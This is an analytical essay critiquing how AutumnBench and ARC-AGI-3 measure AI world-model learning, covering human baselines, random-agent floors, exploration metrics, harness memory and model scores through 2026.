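| Material | 129 problems | 414 candidate environments |
| Attempts | 20 per problem | About ten per environment |
| Work per person | Five problems of one type | About nine environments in 90 minutes |
| Answer to low effort | Takes a high percentile | Excludes the session |
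| The "human" | 80th-percentile score on each problem | Median player among those who finished each level |
| Human score | 90.2% | 100% by definition |

Warrier and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each person first took a tutorial on the controls for one type of task.

ARC Prize tested members of the public at a dedicated centre and did not tell them that the study was related to AI. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, participants received $115 to $140 for the session, plus $5 for each game they finished. After 20 minutes on one game, they got a prompt to wrap up, and after 30 minutes they had to stop.

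Each person got only one attempt at each game, because a second attempt would partly measure memory. For the same reason, ARC Prize didn't calculate its baselines from the people who had played the preview games on its website. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* (2025), some of them may have played anonymously before logging in, so their first recorded run may not have been their first attempt.

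The study produced 2,893 attempts, with a median length of 7.4 minutes. That is only seven attempts per candidate environment, so many of the candidates must have had fewer than ten. It is also about six per person, although people typically went through nine games in a session. Part of the difference probably comes from how ARC Prize defines an attempt, which has to include more than 30 actions. Someone who gives up after 20 actions therefore doesn't count as having failed, which makes the games look slightly easier than they were. (The number of participants also varies between ARC Prize's publications. ARC Prize gave it as 458 on 14 April 2026, six days before the technical report gave it as 486.)

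### AutumnBench's 80th-percentile human

Warrier and colleagues wanted their human score to represent an average person who takes the task seriously. Online participants varied a lot despite screening, and the researchers attributed much of this to effort rather than ability, so they used the 80th percentile of the 20 human scores for each problem.

On a problem scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, the 80th percentile of 20 people's scores is 1 if at least five of them succeed. If 30% of people solved each problem, the "human" would score 100%.

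The percentile also rewards luck. Suppose 20 people guess on a masked-frame problem, where one of six options is right. At least five of them will be right 23% of the time, so a crowd of guessers would score about 23%, compared with 17% for a single guesser. (The published human scores include 0.38, 0.52 and 0.73 on masked-frame problems, which a percentile of right and wrong answers shouldn't produce. The actual calculation may therefore have been more complicated.)

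The models got no such help, because each had one run per problem. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of them, scored 39.9%. We can't tell from one run how it would do under the human rule:

- If it had a 40% chance on every problem, at least five of 20 runs would succeed 95% of the time, and it would score about 95%.
- If it always solved the same 40% of problems and never solved the others, it would still score 40%.

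The 50-point gap between Opus 4.6 and the human baseline probably reflects both a real difference in ability and the different rules for scoring models and people. In 12 of the 43 worlds, every model scored zero on all three tasks, which would be very unlikely if each model had the same chance of success in every world. A fairer comparison would run each model 20 times and use its 80th-percentile score, as the human baseline does, or compare its average with the average participant's.

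### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize kept a candidate environment only if at least two people, working independently, finished all its levels. If fewer did, the designers looked at where players dropped out, watched the replays, and revised the game. The claim that people can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3 therefore reflects how the games were selected and doesn't mean that a typical person can solve them all.

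The filter lets some hard games through. If one person in ten can finish a game, there is a 26% chance that at least two of ten testers will finish it, which is enough for it to pass. If one in five can, the chance rises to 62%. Designers can also revise and retest a game, which gives it another chance to pass.

ARC Prize has published 342 human replays of the 25 public games. Players finished the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. The rate varies widely between games:

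| Game | Players | Finished | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| r11l | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| cd82 | 11 | 8 | 73% |
| tr87 | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| ft09 | 10 | 4 | 40% |
| lp85 | 54 | 15 | 28% |
| sp80 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| bp35 | 14 | 2 | 14% |

In 15 of the 25 games, most players failed to finish. The private games are harder for people as well as AI, so their completion rates are probably lower. With so few players per game, each game's completion rate is also imprecise. Even if a quarter of people couldn't finish r11l, there would be a 6% chance of ten players all finishing it.

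Players who fail to finish a game may have completed most of its levels or none. In bp35, at least ten of the 14 players completed six or more of the nine levels. In ft09, six of the ten players completed no more than three of the six levels, and two completed none.

momom2 calls the contrast between 100% for people and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers picked a measure that would produce it, and complains that they don't report an average human score. The accusation goes too far. ARC Prize is open about its selection rule, and models that scored below 1% in March 2026 were far behind ordinary players by any reasonable measure. But the complaint about the missing average is fair.

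The public data allow a rough estimate of its upper limit. For five games, the published list shows how many levels each of the ten players completed. RHAE limits a player's score to the weighted share of levels completed, so even perfectly efficient play could have earned these players no more than the following averages:

| Game | Highest possible average score |
|---|---|
| r11l | 100% |
| ar25 | 74% |
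| vc33 | 71% |
| ft09 | 46% |
| ka59 | 44% |
| Average | 67% |

The real average for first-time players must be lower, because many of them used more actions than the baseline. An agent that scored 67% on these games would therefore have beaten that average, although it would seem to be a third short of human level.

The baseline also leaves out everyone who failed the level. This matters most in late levels, which carry the most weight. Only two of 14 players finished the last level of bp35. The baseline there is the upper median of their action counts, which is the larger of the two, so it depends on a single person. An agent that matches it has finished a level that 12 of the 14 players did not.

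### How much players differ in efficiency

About half of the people who finish a level need more actions than the baseline, because the baseline is a median. The differences can be large. In the preview games, some people took more than 600 actions.

*ARC-AGI-3* compares the baseline with two lower counts. One is an estimate of the fewest actions a player who already knows the rules would need to win a level. The other is the fewest that anyone took on a first attempt. ARC Prize treats the difference between these two as the number of actions needed to explore and learn the rules.

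This is a useful idea, but the second count comes from a different person on each level, so no real player may have been that efficient throughout. The count also reflects luck, because a player who happens to try the right thing first needs little exploration. The median avoids this problem but includes clumsy execution as well as exploration.

### Fairness of the comparison

People and models face different conditions in AutumnBench, and the differences don't all favour the same side:

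| Difference | Designers' reason | Probably favours |
|---|---|---|
| People see a picture, while models read arrays of colour names | The Autumn language supports an interface suited to each | People |
| People play in real time, while models can take as long as they like | Real-time play resembles natural exploration | Mostly models |
| The human score comes from 20 attempts, each model's from one | Online participants vary in effort, and model runs are expensive | People |

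People also do five problems of the same type, so by the fifth they have practiced the format, while the models get one problem at a time. But a model receives the full history of its actions and observations at every step, whereas a person has to remember what happened.

The tutorial could also have given humans an advantage. Warrier and colleagues tested this by adding worked examples from it to the models' prompts on 24 problems. The average score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 0.18 to 0.22, that of Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 0.26 to 0.14, and that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed at 0.17. With only 24 problems, chance could explain these changes, but there is no sign that the missing tutorial caused most of the gap between humans and models.

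The effect of the picture is harder to judge. A tester could measure it by giving people the arrays of colour names, or by giving the picture to models that accept images. People would probably do much worse with arrays, but this wouldn't show that models have the same difficulty, because models have far more practice at reading text.

ARC Prize avoided the timing problem by making its games turn-based, because it wanted to test reasoning rather than perception or reflexes. But people had up to 30 minutes per game and no limit on actions, whereas models are cut off at five times the human median number of actions. A person who needed six times the median could still count as having solved the game.

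The time limit probably had little effect on the human results. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, compared with 8.1 minutes for successful ones, so most people who failed gave up long before the limit. They lost only the $5 bonus by giving up, and they could try to earn it on an easier game. The completion rates therefore reflect patience as well as ability, and a larger bonus might have raised them.

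### The random agent

The random agent in AutumnBench has no memory. At each step it chooses with equal odds among a click, the four arrow keys and the no-op, and if it clicks, it picks a random cell. Warrier and colleagues ran it about 50 times in each world, for up to 1,000 steps.

On masked frames, it picks the right option one time in six. In planning, its average success rate is 39.9%, but results vary widely between problems. It always succeeds on nine and never on 13.

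In change detection, a random agent triggers the change 80% of the time on average, and in 24 worlds it always does. To score, an agent must also mark the right frame, so roughly 0.8 is the ceiling for an agent that explores at random but recognises every change at once. The floor is about 0.16, the score for acting at random and marking the last frame.

These floors change how the models' scores look:

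| Agent | Masked frames | Planning | Change detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random agent | 16.7% | 39.9% | About 16% |
| o3 | 27.9% | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30.2% | 34.9% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 44.2% | 55.8% | 19.8% |

Opus 4.6 seems to be better at planning than at masked frames. To allow for the floors, we can calculate how much of the distance between the floor $f$ and a perfect score each score $s$ covers:

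$$\frac{s - f}{1 - f}$$

The result is 33% for masked frames and 26% for planning, so the order reverses. In change detection, Opus 4.6 scores barely above the floor.

The other five models in the paper all scored below the random agent in planning. This doesn't necessarily mean they plan worse than chance. The random agent had 1,000 steps and needed 679 on average, and a model that stops much sooner has fewer chances to reach the goal by accident. A fair baseline would give the random agent the same number of steps as the model. Successes on the 13 problems that the random agent never solved are better evidence of planning, so it would help to report them separately.

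On masked frames, o3 got 12 of 43 problems right. Guessing would do at least that well about 4% of the time, so this score is only weak evidence that o3 learned anything about the worlds. Opus 4.6 got 19 right, far more than guessing could plausibly achieve.

The random agent's results also show how much the choice of percentile matters. If we score it by the human rule, taking the 80th percentile of its 20 runs in each world, its planning score rises from 40% to about 48%. That is much closer to the 55.8% that Opus 4.6 scored with one run per problem.

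Random agents score much lower on ARC-AGI-3 because ARC Prize checks against random play, so even a score of a few percent is hard to explain by luck.

### The agent with the true rules

Warrier and colleagues also built an agent that can run the true program of each world. It did significantly worse than the human on all three tasks, even though it didn't have to learn anything. They conclude that agents need better ways to reason under uncertainty and over long horizons.

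People beat the reference agent on both masked frames and change detection, so an agent that knows the rules could score higher than it does. The paper describes the reference agent's results on these tasks as an upper bound only for agents that work by predicting the next state. The reference agent's weaknesses come from how it uses the program.

For masked frames, the agent runs the program with the recorded actions and picks the option that best matches the final frame. This should always work in a deterministic world. In a random world, the agent runs the program 10,000 times and combines the results, but the method as described doesn't use the visible parts of the recording. Suppose an object drifts left or right at random, and the recording shows it near the left edge just before the mask appears. A person would expect it to be near the left edge in the last frame too. The agent's simulations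 all begin at the start of the recording, so on average they put the object near its starting position. A predictor with the same rules would do better if it discarded simulations that conflict with the visible cells.

For change detection, the agent runs the old and new versions of the world with the same random actions and reports the first step at which the grids differ. One problem is that random actions may not trigger the change, whereas an agent that knew the rules could deliberately test each one.

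Second, grids in a random world can differ even under the same rules. If the probe in the treasure hunt is next to the nearest treasure, two independent runs will show bars of different lengths in two-thirds of steps. Unless the runs share their random draws, the agent will usually report a change too early, which scores zero. Repeating the comparison 10,000 times doesn't solve this if most repeats give a false alarm. The agent should instead check whether a frame was possible under the old rules, which is how AutumnBench defines a change.

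The agent plans by breadth-first search, trying shorter sequences of actions before longer ones. Warrier and colleagues capped the search at a depth and breadth of 10, so it can't find plans longer than 10 actions. If breadth means the number of actions tried from each state, the search also skips 251 of the 261 actions on a 16×16 grid.

The search needs some cap, because there are about $10^{24}$ sequences of ten actions on such a grid. But a person who knows the rules ignores clicks that do nothing and thinks in larger steps, such as "move the block to the wall". A program could similarly search less by merging sequences that lead to the same state, as ARC Prize's validation software does. Warrier and colleagues accept that a trained agent might plan better than the capped search, and call the planning result only a reference point.

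The agent fell short of the human score, but that score is the 80th percentile of 20 attempts, so the agent may still have done better than the average participant. The agent's results show that an agent can have perfect rules and still use them badly. A better solver with the same program could score much higher, so the results don't show how much perfect rules can help. The ideal observer in Alchemy is a better model for a reference agent of this kind, because it uses everything it has seen.

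## Diagnosing why models fail on AutumnBench

Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning*, tested five models on AutumnBench and later added a sixth, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Against a human score of 90.2%, the models did as follows:

| Model | Overall | Change detection | Masked frames | Planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.9% | 19.8% | 44.2% | 55.8% |
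| o3 | 27.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 32.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 25.6% | 9.5% | 30.2% | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.9% | 20.3% | 25.6% | 14.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.4% | 11.6% | 25.6% | 20.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.7% | 7.7% | 19.5% | 20.9% |

(Claude 4 Sonnet's three task scores average 24.9%, slightly less than the overall figure in the paper.)

All six models are several generations old. Some newer models score close to 100% on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 4.6 scored 0.50%, so the AutumnBench results apply to the AI of 2025 and early 2026. They are still a useful example of how to find out why an agent fails, because the researchers also analysed how the models explored.

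### How the models took the test

Each model had one run per problem and received the grid as text, along with the full history of its actions and observations. It could also keep notes in a scratchpad.

Each model attempted each problem only once, so chance affects the scores. If all 129 problems were equally hard for o3, its score would shift by up to about 8 points either way in 95% of reruns. The real variation is smaller, because a model will nearly always solve some problems and almost never solve others. Even so, o3's lead of 1.9 points over Claude 4 Sonnet is far too small to rank them.

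The setup may also have caused some of the failures. The software didn't add a model's private reasoning to the history, so at the next step the model had only its notes and the record of what happened. GPT-6 Astra did much better on ARC-AGI-3 when the software preserved its reasoning, though nobody knows whether the older models would have gained as much on AutumnBench.

The prompt also misleadingly told models to use the scratchpad because they could "only observe the most recent states", although each request contained the full history. A model that believed this claim might rely on a mistaken note instead of checking the original frames.

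Running out of memory doesn't explain the low scores. By the last step, Claude 4 Sonnet's history averaged 13,271 tokens (short pieces of text), or 1.3% of what the model could take in. A 16×16 frame needs at least 256 tokens, one for each cell's colour name, so a history of that length could hold about 50 such frames, including those from the test phase. Warrier and colleagues also found no relation between history length and score for o3, and only a weak positive one for Qwen3.

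### How focused the actions are

Warrier and colleagues attribute the gap between humans and models to differences in exploration and in how they update their beliefs. One of their measures of exploration is normalised perplexity, which describes how evenly an agent spreads its actions over the options it uses. For a short window of actions, let $p(a)$ be the share of each action $a$ and $K$ the number of different actions. Then

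$$H = -\sum_a p(a) \log_2 p(a), \qquad \text{normalised perplexity} = \frac{2^H - 1}{K - 1}$$

The result is 1 if the agent uses all $K$ actions equally often and approaches 0 if it nearly always uses the same one. Four windows of eight actions in the ball world, where a red button reverses a rolling ball, give these values:

| Actions in the window | $K$ | $H$ | Normalised perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
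| Clicks on eight different cells | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| The button five times, three other actions once each | 4 | 1.55 | 0.64 |
| The button and the no-op, four times each | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Seven no-ops and one click on the button | 2 | 0.54 | 0.46 |

Warrier and colleagues then summarize perplexity with two numbers. The final value shows how focused the agent was when it stopped exploring. The area under the curve averages perplexity over the whole interaction, so an agent that becomes focused early gets a lower value. For example, the area is 0.6 if perplexity drops from 1 to 0.2 halfway through the interaction, but 0.28 if it drops a tenth of the way through.

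People had lower values than the models on both summaries, and the researchers take this as a sign that people learned better world models. This inference is weak, as the table shows. In the third window, the agent runs a sensible experiment by comparing what happens when it clicks with what happens when it waits, yet this window gets the same value as eight clicks on different cells. The fourth window has the lowest value, but the agent may just be watching or may have lost interest.

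### Resets and waiting

The second measure is the share of an agent's actions that are resets or no-ops. For people, resets and no-ops each made up 12.5% of actions. Warrier and colleagues report that the two together made up less than 7% of the models' actions, though this contradicts the 11.5% they give for o3. Even 11.5% is less than half the human total of 25%.

These shares count each distinct action only once. A person who uses eight different actions, including the reset, gets a reset share of 12.5% whether they reset once or fifty times. The shares therefore show whether an agent tried these actions, but are a poor measure of how much it relied on them. A separate count shows that people also reset more often than the models.

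An agent that clicks on more distinct cells gets a lower reset share, because a click on each cell counts as a different action. This can't explain the gap, since people clicked on more distinct cells than Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in 31 of the 43 worlds. Trying more cells isn't always better. In one of the other worlds, people clicked on only one cell on average, while the three models averaged between 7.7 and 11.3.

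Comparing people's and models' no-ops is unfair to the models, because people produce no-ops automatically whenever they pause. Comparing resets doesn't have this problem, because both people and models have to choose to reset.

### What agents do after a reset

An agent that uses resets for experiments should repeat roughly what it did before, with a small change. To measure this, Warrier and colleagues compare a window of actions just before each reset with a window just after it. They find the longest sequence of actions that appears in both in the same order, ignoring gaps, and divide its length by the window's length.

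Here is a shortened example from the ball world:

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the reset | Click | No-op | No-op | No-op |
| After the reset | Click | Click | No-op | No-op |

Both windows contain a click followed by two no-ops, so the similarity is 3/4. This is a good experiment because the two attempts differ only in the second action, so any difference in how the ball moves must come from the second click.

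The average similarity was 0.637 for people and between 0.188 (o3) and 0.360 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) for the models. The differences are much too large to be due to chance, but some of the gap may come from the interface, because the measure includes no-ops. Even at the slowest speed, three frames per second, a person who pauses to think for five seconds before and after a reset adds 15 no-ops on each side. If the window is ten actions long, both windows contain only no-ops and match perfectly, even though the person hasn't repeated an experiment.

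A simple check would be to count each run of no-ops as one action and see how much of the gap remains.

The measure can also miss real experiments. Each window covers 6% of the interaction, with a minimum of 10 actions and a maximum of 50. If an agent takes 40 actions, resets, and repeats the first 10 exactly, the measure with a 10-action window compares the repeated actions with actions 31 to 40 of the first attempt, which may be completely different.

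Across the five models, higher similarity wasn't associated with higher scores. o3 had the lowest similarity and the highest score, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest similarity and the second-lowest score. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results give no reason to think a model would do better simply by repeating itself after resets.

### Rule coverage

A more direct measure is rule coverage, the share of a world's rules that take effect while the agent explores. People covered 92.5% on average, and the models between 69% and 82.5%. This puts the models at a disadvantage, because an agent can hardly learn a rule it has never seen take effect.

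But an agent can also trigger a rule and misunderstand it, like the agent in the ball world that thought the button sent the ball left. Coverage doesn't distinguish that agent from one that has understood the button.

Within each model, the worlds with higher coverage tended to be the ones with higher scores:

| Agent | Correlation between coverage and score | $p$-value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.397 | 0.008 |
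| o3 | 0.387 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.344 | 0.024 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.307 | 0.045 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.291 | 0.058 |
| Human | 0.019 | 0.902 |

The human correlation is close to zero, probably because people covered nearly all the rules and scored well almost everywhere, which leaves little variation to explain. For the models, coverage accounts for about 8% to 16% of the variation in scores between worlds (the squared correlations).

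Even this share may not be an effect of exploration. Some worlds have only one simple rule, which is easy both to trigger and to learn. Coverage and scores would both be higher in those worlds even if coverage had no effect on scores. Understanding the rules could also increase coverage, because an agent that already has a good idea of them knows what to try next. All five models explored the same 43 worlds, so differences in how simple the rules are would affect all five correlations, and their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

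Another reason for doubt is that the models triggered more than two-thirds of the rules, yet the best of the five scored 27.5%. The rules they missed could still have lowered their scores a lot if the tests happened to depend on them, but it is at least as likely that the models failed to learn from much of what they saw. The trained agent in Alchemy, the potion game, had the same weakness.

### An experiment that would settle it

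To find out how much exploration matters, a researcher could give a model the record of a person's exploration and then run the usual test. If Opus 4.6's score rose from 40% to 80%, its own exploration would be the main problem. If the score stayed at 40%, that would suggest the model couldn't use good evidence.

The experiment would need a second group of runs in which the model gets a record of its own earlier exploration. This group would show whether reading a finished record instead of producing one is enough to change the score. The researcher would also have to shorten the long stretches of no-ops in the human records and run each problem several times.

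The reverse experiment, giving people only a model's record, would be just as informative. If they could pass the test, the model had gathered enough evidence but failed to draw the right conclusions from it. Comparing the results of the two experiments would show how much each cause contributes, which correlations can't do.

### Failing to revise a rule

The second cause that Warrier and colleagues propose is that models sometimes notice that the recording in a masked-frame problem conflicts with the rules they inferred while exploring, but still answer according to those rules.

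The published example is Claude 4 Sonnet's scratchpad in a world called 6JVMF. The world's program has seven lines, one object type and one event handler, and its dynamics are partly random. The recording suggests that a blue cell moves at random and that each click adds another.

Claude began by pressing the right arrow key, and the blue cell moved left. It wrote that the arrow keys control the cell in reverse. After trying the other keys, it decided instead that the left key moves the cell right and the other three move it left. Claude noted that the cell behaved inconsistently near the edge of the grid, but explained this as bouncing. It also noted that clicks had no effect. Claude did not record any no-op actions in its notes from this phase, although a few would have shown the cell moving by itself.

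In the first step of the recording, the cell moved although nobody had pressed anything. Claude recognised that this was new and wrote that it "reveals automatic downward movement/gravity!" Over the next few frames, it changed its explanation from gravity to an oscillation, then a cycle, then steady upward movement. When the mask appeared, Claude expected the cell to continue upward. After several clicks behind the mask, more blue cells appeared outside it. Claude finally chose an incorrect option that seemed to match the click positions.

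This doesn't fit the proposed explanation very well. Claude gave up its rule about the arrow keys at once and eventually dropped its belief that clicks do nothing. But it never questioned its assumption that the cell follows a fixed pattern. It needed to consider that the movement might be random, and it didn't mention that possibility in any of its notes.

The notes also contain errors in reading the grid. While exploring, Claude described a move from (7, 7) to (6, 7) as left, but during the test it described the same move as up. To locate the clicks within the mask, it subtracted 4 from both coordinates, although it had said the mask started at row 2 and column 4. If clicks add cells, it also missed the new cells while exploring. These errors would have caused trouble even for a model that revised its beliefs perfectly.

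Claude did solve the planning problem in this world, but so does random play, every time.

One example can't show how common any of these mistakes is. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes a more systematic method. The team collected the logs and reasoning from every public game the two models had played and wrote a correct strategy for each game. It then had coding agents compare the reasoning with the strategy and look for patterns across games. This method would suit AutumnBench because each world's program already contains the correct rules. A person would still need to check a sample, since the coding agents can misread logs.

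A designer could also test belief revision directly with two versions of the same ball-world problem. In the first, the mask would start just before the frame that exposes the agent's mistake about the button, and in the second, just after it. Agents that revise their rules would do much better on the second version, where they can see that frame, while agents that don't revise them would do about equally badly on both.

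### Cost and prompts

Warrier and colleagues also asked whether spending more on computing raises scores. Average scores rose with cost in 25 of the 43 worlds and stayed flat or fell in the other 18. By task, scores rose with cost in 16 worlds for masked frames, 16 for planning and 14 for change detection.

The 18 worlds must include the 12 in which every model scored zero on all three tasks, because a score that is always zero can't rise. Higher cost therefore went with higher scores in 25 of the 31 worlds where at least one model scored above zero. This is more encouraging than the original figure, but it doesn't show what it would take to solve the hardest 12.

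Costs vary largely because the researchers compared different models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3, which they added to widen the range. An expensive model may differ from a cheap one in its training as well as in how much computing it uses. To isolate the effect of computing, a tester would have to run one model with several reasoning budgets.

Changes to the prompt made little difference, and most moved a model's score by less than about 0.1. The check that added worked examples from the human tutorial used 24 problems, so a change of 0.1 there means two or three more or fewer correct answers. That is enough problems to rule out that a better prompt would have closed a gap of more than 60 points, but too few to detect an improvement of 5 points.

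### Random and deterministic worlds

The models scored higher in random worlds than in deterministic ones, while people did about equally well in both. This is surprising, because an agent in a random world needs more evidence to learn the same rule.

The most likely explanation is that the random worlds are simpler in other ways. According to the program statistics in the first version of the paper, the median random world has three event handlers and the median deterministic world has six, so an agent in a random world often has fewer effects of its own actions to discover.

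The tests may also be easier in random worlds. Only one masked-frame option is allowed to be right, so designers of a random world can't use wrong options that are merely unlikely. In planning, random play reaches the target in about 46% of attempts in random worlds and about 35% in deterministic ones. These differences could explain the models' results even if the models have no special ability to handle randomness, and Claude's notes on 6JVMF show no sign of one.

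To test this, a designer could build pairs of worlds that have the same rules except that one adds a random element.

### Would better models be enough?

Warrier and colleagues conclude that human-level performance will require advances in designing experiments, judging uncertainty and revising beliefs. In some worlds, extra spending never helped, and they describe this as a sign of "fundamental reasoning limitations" that more resources alone can't overcome.

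The later result for Opus 4.6 makes the strong version of this claim less plausible. Opus 4.6 beat o3 by 12.4 points, and two equally good models would differ by that much at most about 3% of the time. As far as anyone outside Anthropic can tell, Opus 4.6 came from ordinary progress in general-purpose AI, not a special effort to do well on AutumnBench. Across the six models, AutumnBench scores also rose with scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software (rank correlation 0.89).

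However, the gain was uneven. Opus 4.6 beat o3 by 16 points on masked frames and 23 on planning, but scored 2 points lower on change detection. That task may depend most on the abilities Warrier and colleagues have in mind, because an agent has to decide whether a surprising frame means that the world has changed or that its own rule was wrong. An agent scores zero if it marks a frame too early, but it can also score zero if it never triggers the change. The scores alone don't show which mistake Opus 4.6 made.

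The two explanations may be compatible, since a stronger model may score higher because it designs better experiments and revises its beliefs more readily, even if nobody trained it to do so. The published comparison of behaviour after resets covers only the five older models, so it can't show whether Opus 4.6 explored differently. Applying the exploration measures to Opus 4.6 and a current model, with several runs per problem, would show whether exploration improves along with the scores.

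## Running language models on ARC-AGI-3: memory, harnesses and scores

In ARC Prize's early ARC-AGI-3 tests, the models lost their private reasoning after every step, a weakness AutumnBench also had. Later tests ran the same models with and without their past reasoning, and the scores differed by tens of percentage points.

### From a frame to an action

To play a game, a language model needs a harness, the software that shows it the game, carries out its actions and keeps its memory. Each turn has five steps:

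1. The game returns a frame.
2. The harness turns the frame into text, with a symbol for each cell.
3. It sends this text to the model, along with whatever it has kept of the earlier turns.
4. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and sometimes a short note.
5. The harness passes the action to the game and stores the reply.

The model doesn't change during a game. At each turn it can use only its training and what the harness sends, so the harness has to include every discovery in later inputs.

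Suppose a model works out in its private reasoning on turn 12 that a yellow bar is a move counter and that the level fails when the bar runs out. It then replies "left". If the harness deletes the reasoning, the model can see on turn 13 that it moved left, but not what it concluded about the bar. It may reach the same conclusion again from the old frames, or it may decide that the bar is a wall. A saved note such as "yellow bar = moves remaining" would have preserved the conclusion.

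ARC Prize now uses two harnesses that treat memory differently. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read. It also uses compaction, which shortens a long history so the model can continue. ARC Prize accepts results from either harness on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*.

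### How quickly frames fill the context window

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. A full-size frame has $64 \times 64 = 4{,}096$ cells. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), its models use about one token for each character of a grid, so a frame takes at least 4,096 tokens. The totals grow quickly:

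| What the history contains | Frames | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| One action that triggers a ten-frame animation | 10 | 41,000 |
| A level finished in 20 actions | 20 | 82,000 |
| The same level played to ARC Prize's cut-off, at five times a human median of 20 | 100 | 410,000 |
| Six levels finished in 20 actions each | 120 | 492,000 |

In July 2026, ARC Prize's harness kept at most 175,000 characters of history, enough for about 42 frames, and discarded the oldest messages when it reached that limit. A model that finished six levels in 20 actions each would have lost the first 78 frames by the end. Those frames cover nearly four levels, and any notes the model wrote in them and didn't repeat later would be lost too.

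A larger window delays this but makes each request longer. If the harness sends the whole history every time, the first request contains one frame, the second contains two, and so on. Over 100 actions, the model reads

$$4096 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) \approx 20.7 \text{ million tokens}$$

which is about 50 times as many as the 100 frames contain. A good note is far cheaper, because it can record in a few dozen tokens a rule that took many frames to discover.

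### Scores from March to November 2026

These are the main verified scores on the 55 semi-private games:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Common setup (now the Standard harness) | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| About 1 June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
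| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.46% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% (probably) |
| 10 November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% (probably) |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize lists one score for each model in the last four rows and doesn't name the harness. The three latest scores for the Standard harness come from a news article, Paktechstan's *ARC Prize 2026*. The article also gives Provider Adapter scores for Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra, which match ARC Prize's list. ARC Prize's score for Fable 5.2 is more than 16 points above the Standard figure, so it almost certainly comes from a Provider Adapter run. The only evidence that Gemini 4 Carbon's score does too is that it is close to the others.

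The rise from under 1% to 62.7% took less than six months and didn't depend on the Provider Adapter. The largest early jump came in July, when Opus 5 scored almost four times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol had 15 days earlier. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) notes that there was only time to test the model at one reasoning setting. Opus 5 beat five public games that no model had beaten. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to better logical reasoning, and the model translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections.

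Many models still score far lower. ARC Prize lists Grok 4.7 at 10.05% (September), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81% (October) and Meta's Muse Spark Open at 0.42% (October).

### How the early models failed

In May, ARC Prize studied 160 replays of GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't see how to use it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 knew by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 it had seen another action pour paint. It never combined these facts into a plan to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target pattern, and it scored 0% on the game.

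The models also mistook new games for older ones. GPT-5.5 treated ls20, a game in which the player combines keys, as the brick-breaking game Breakout and used its actions to test rules that didn't apply.

Winning a level didn't always help with the next one either. Opus 4.7 finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions while working from a false theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required it to push objects and match shapes, but Opus 4.7 kept its theory about clicks and never recovered.

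ARC Prize concluded that Opus 4.7 settled on a wrong theory too soon, whereas GPT-5.5 had trouble settling on any theory. In the game ar25, GPT-5.5 correctly described a mirror effect, then compared the game with Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

The harness could explain part of GPT-5.5's behaviour. A model that loses its reasoning after every move has to work out each time what kind of game it is playing, and its answer may change. But ARC Prize based its account of GPT-5.5 on a separate mode that asks the model to describe its thinking, because the scored runs didn't return reasoning. The model may have behaved differently in the scored runs.

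Memory loss is a poor explanation for Opus 4.7's failure in ka59, because the model kept its mistaken theory from one level to the next, which if anything made its performance worse.

### Why ARC Prize first refused harnesses

At the launch, ARC Prize tested models with a minimal prompt and no extra software, hand-made tools or special settings. Some harness is still needed to pass frames and actions between the game and the model. But ARC Prize did not allow software that helps a model play, because the score might then reflect the skill of the people who wrote that software.

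Its main evidence was a harness from researchers at Duke University. ARC Prize's community leaderboard, as copied in *OpenClaw leads official ARC-AGI-3 community leaderboard*, lists them as Alexis Fox, Junlin Wang, Paul Rosu and Bhuwan Dhingra. It describes their system as a coding agent that searches the game's logs and analyses them with Python scripts. The model can look up what it needs, so it no longer has to hold every frame in its context window.

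The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report gives two results for Claude Opus 4.6:

| Game | Without the Duke harness | With the Duke harness |
|---|---|---|
| A variant of tr87 | 0.0% | 97.1% |
| bp35 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The Duke researchers designed the harness around a small set of public games, including ls20 and ft09. ARC Prize therefore took the contrast as a warning that a harness can produce an excellent score on one game without making the model better at unfamiliar games.

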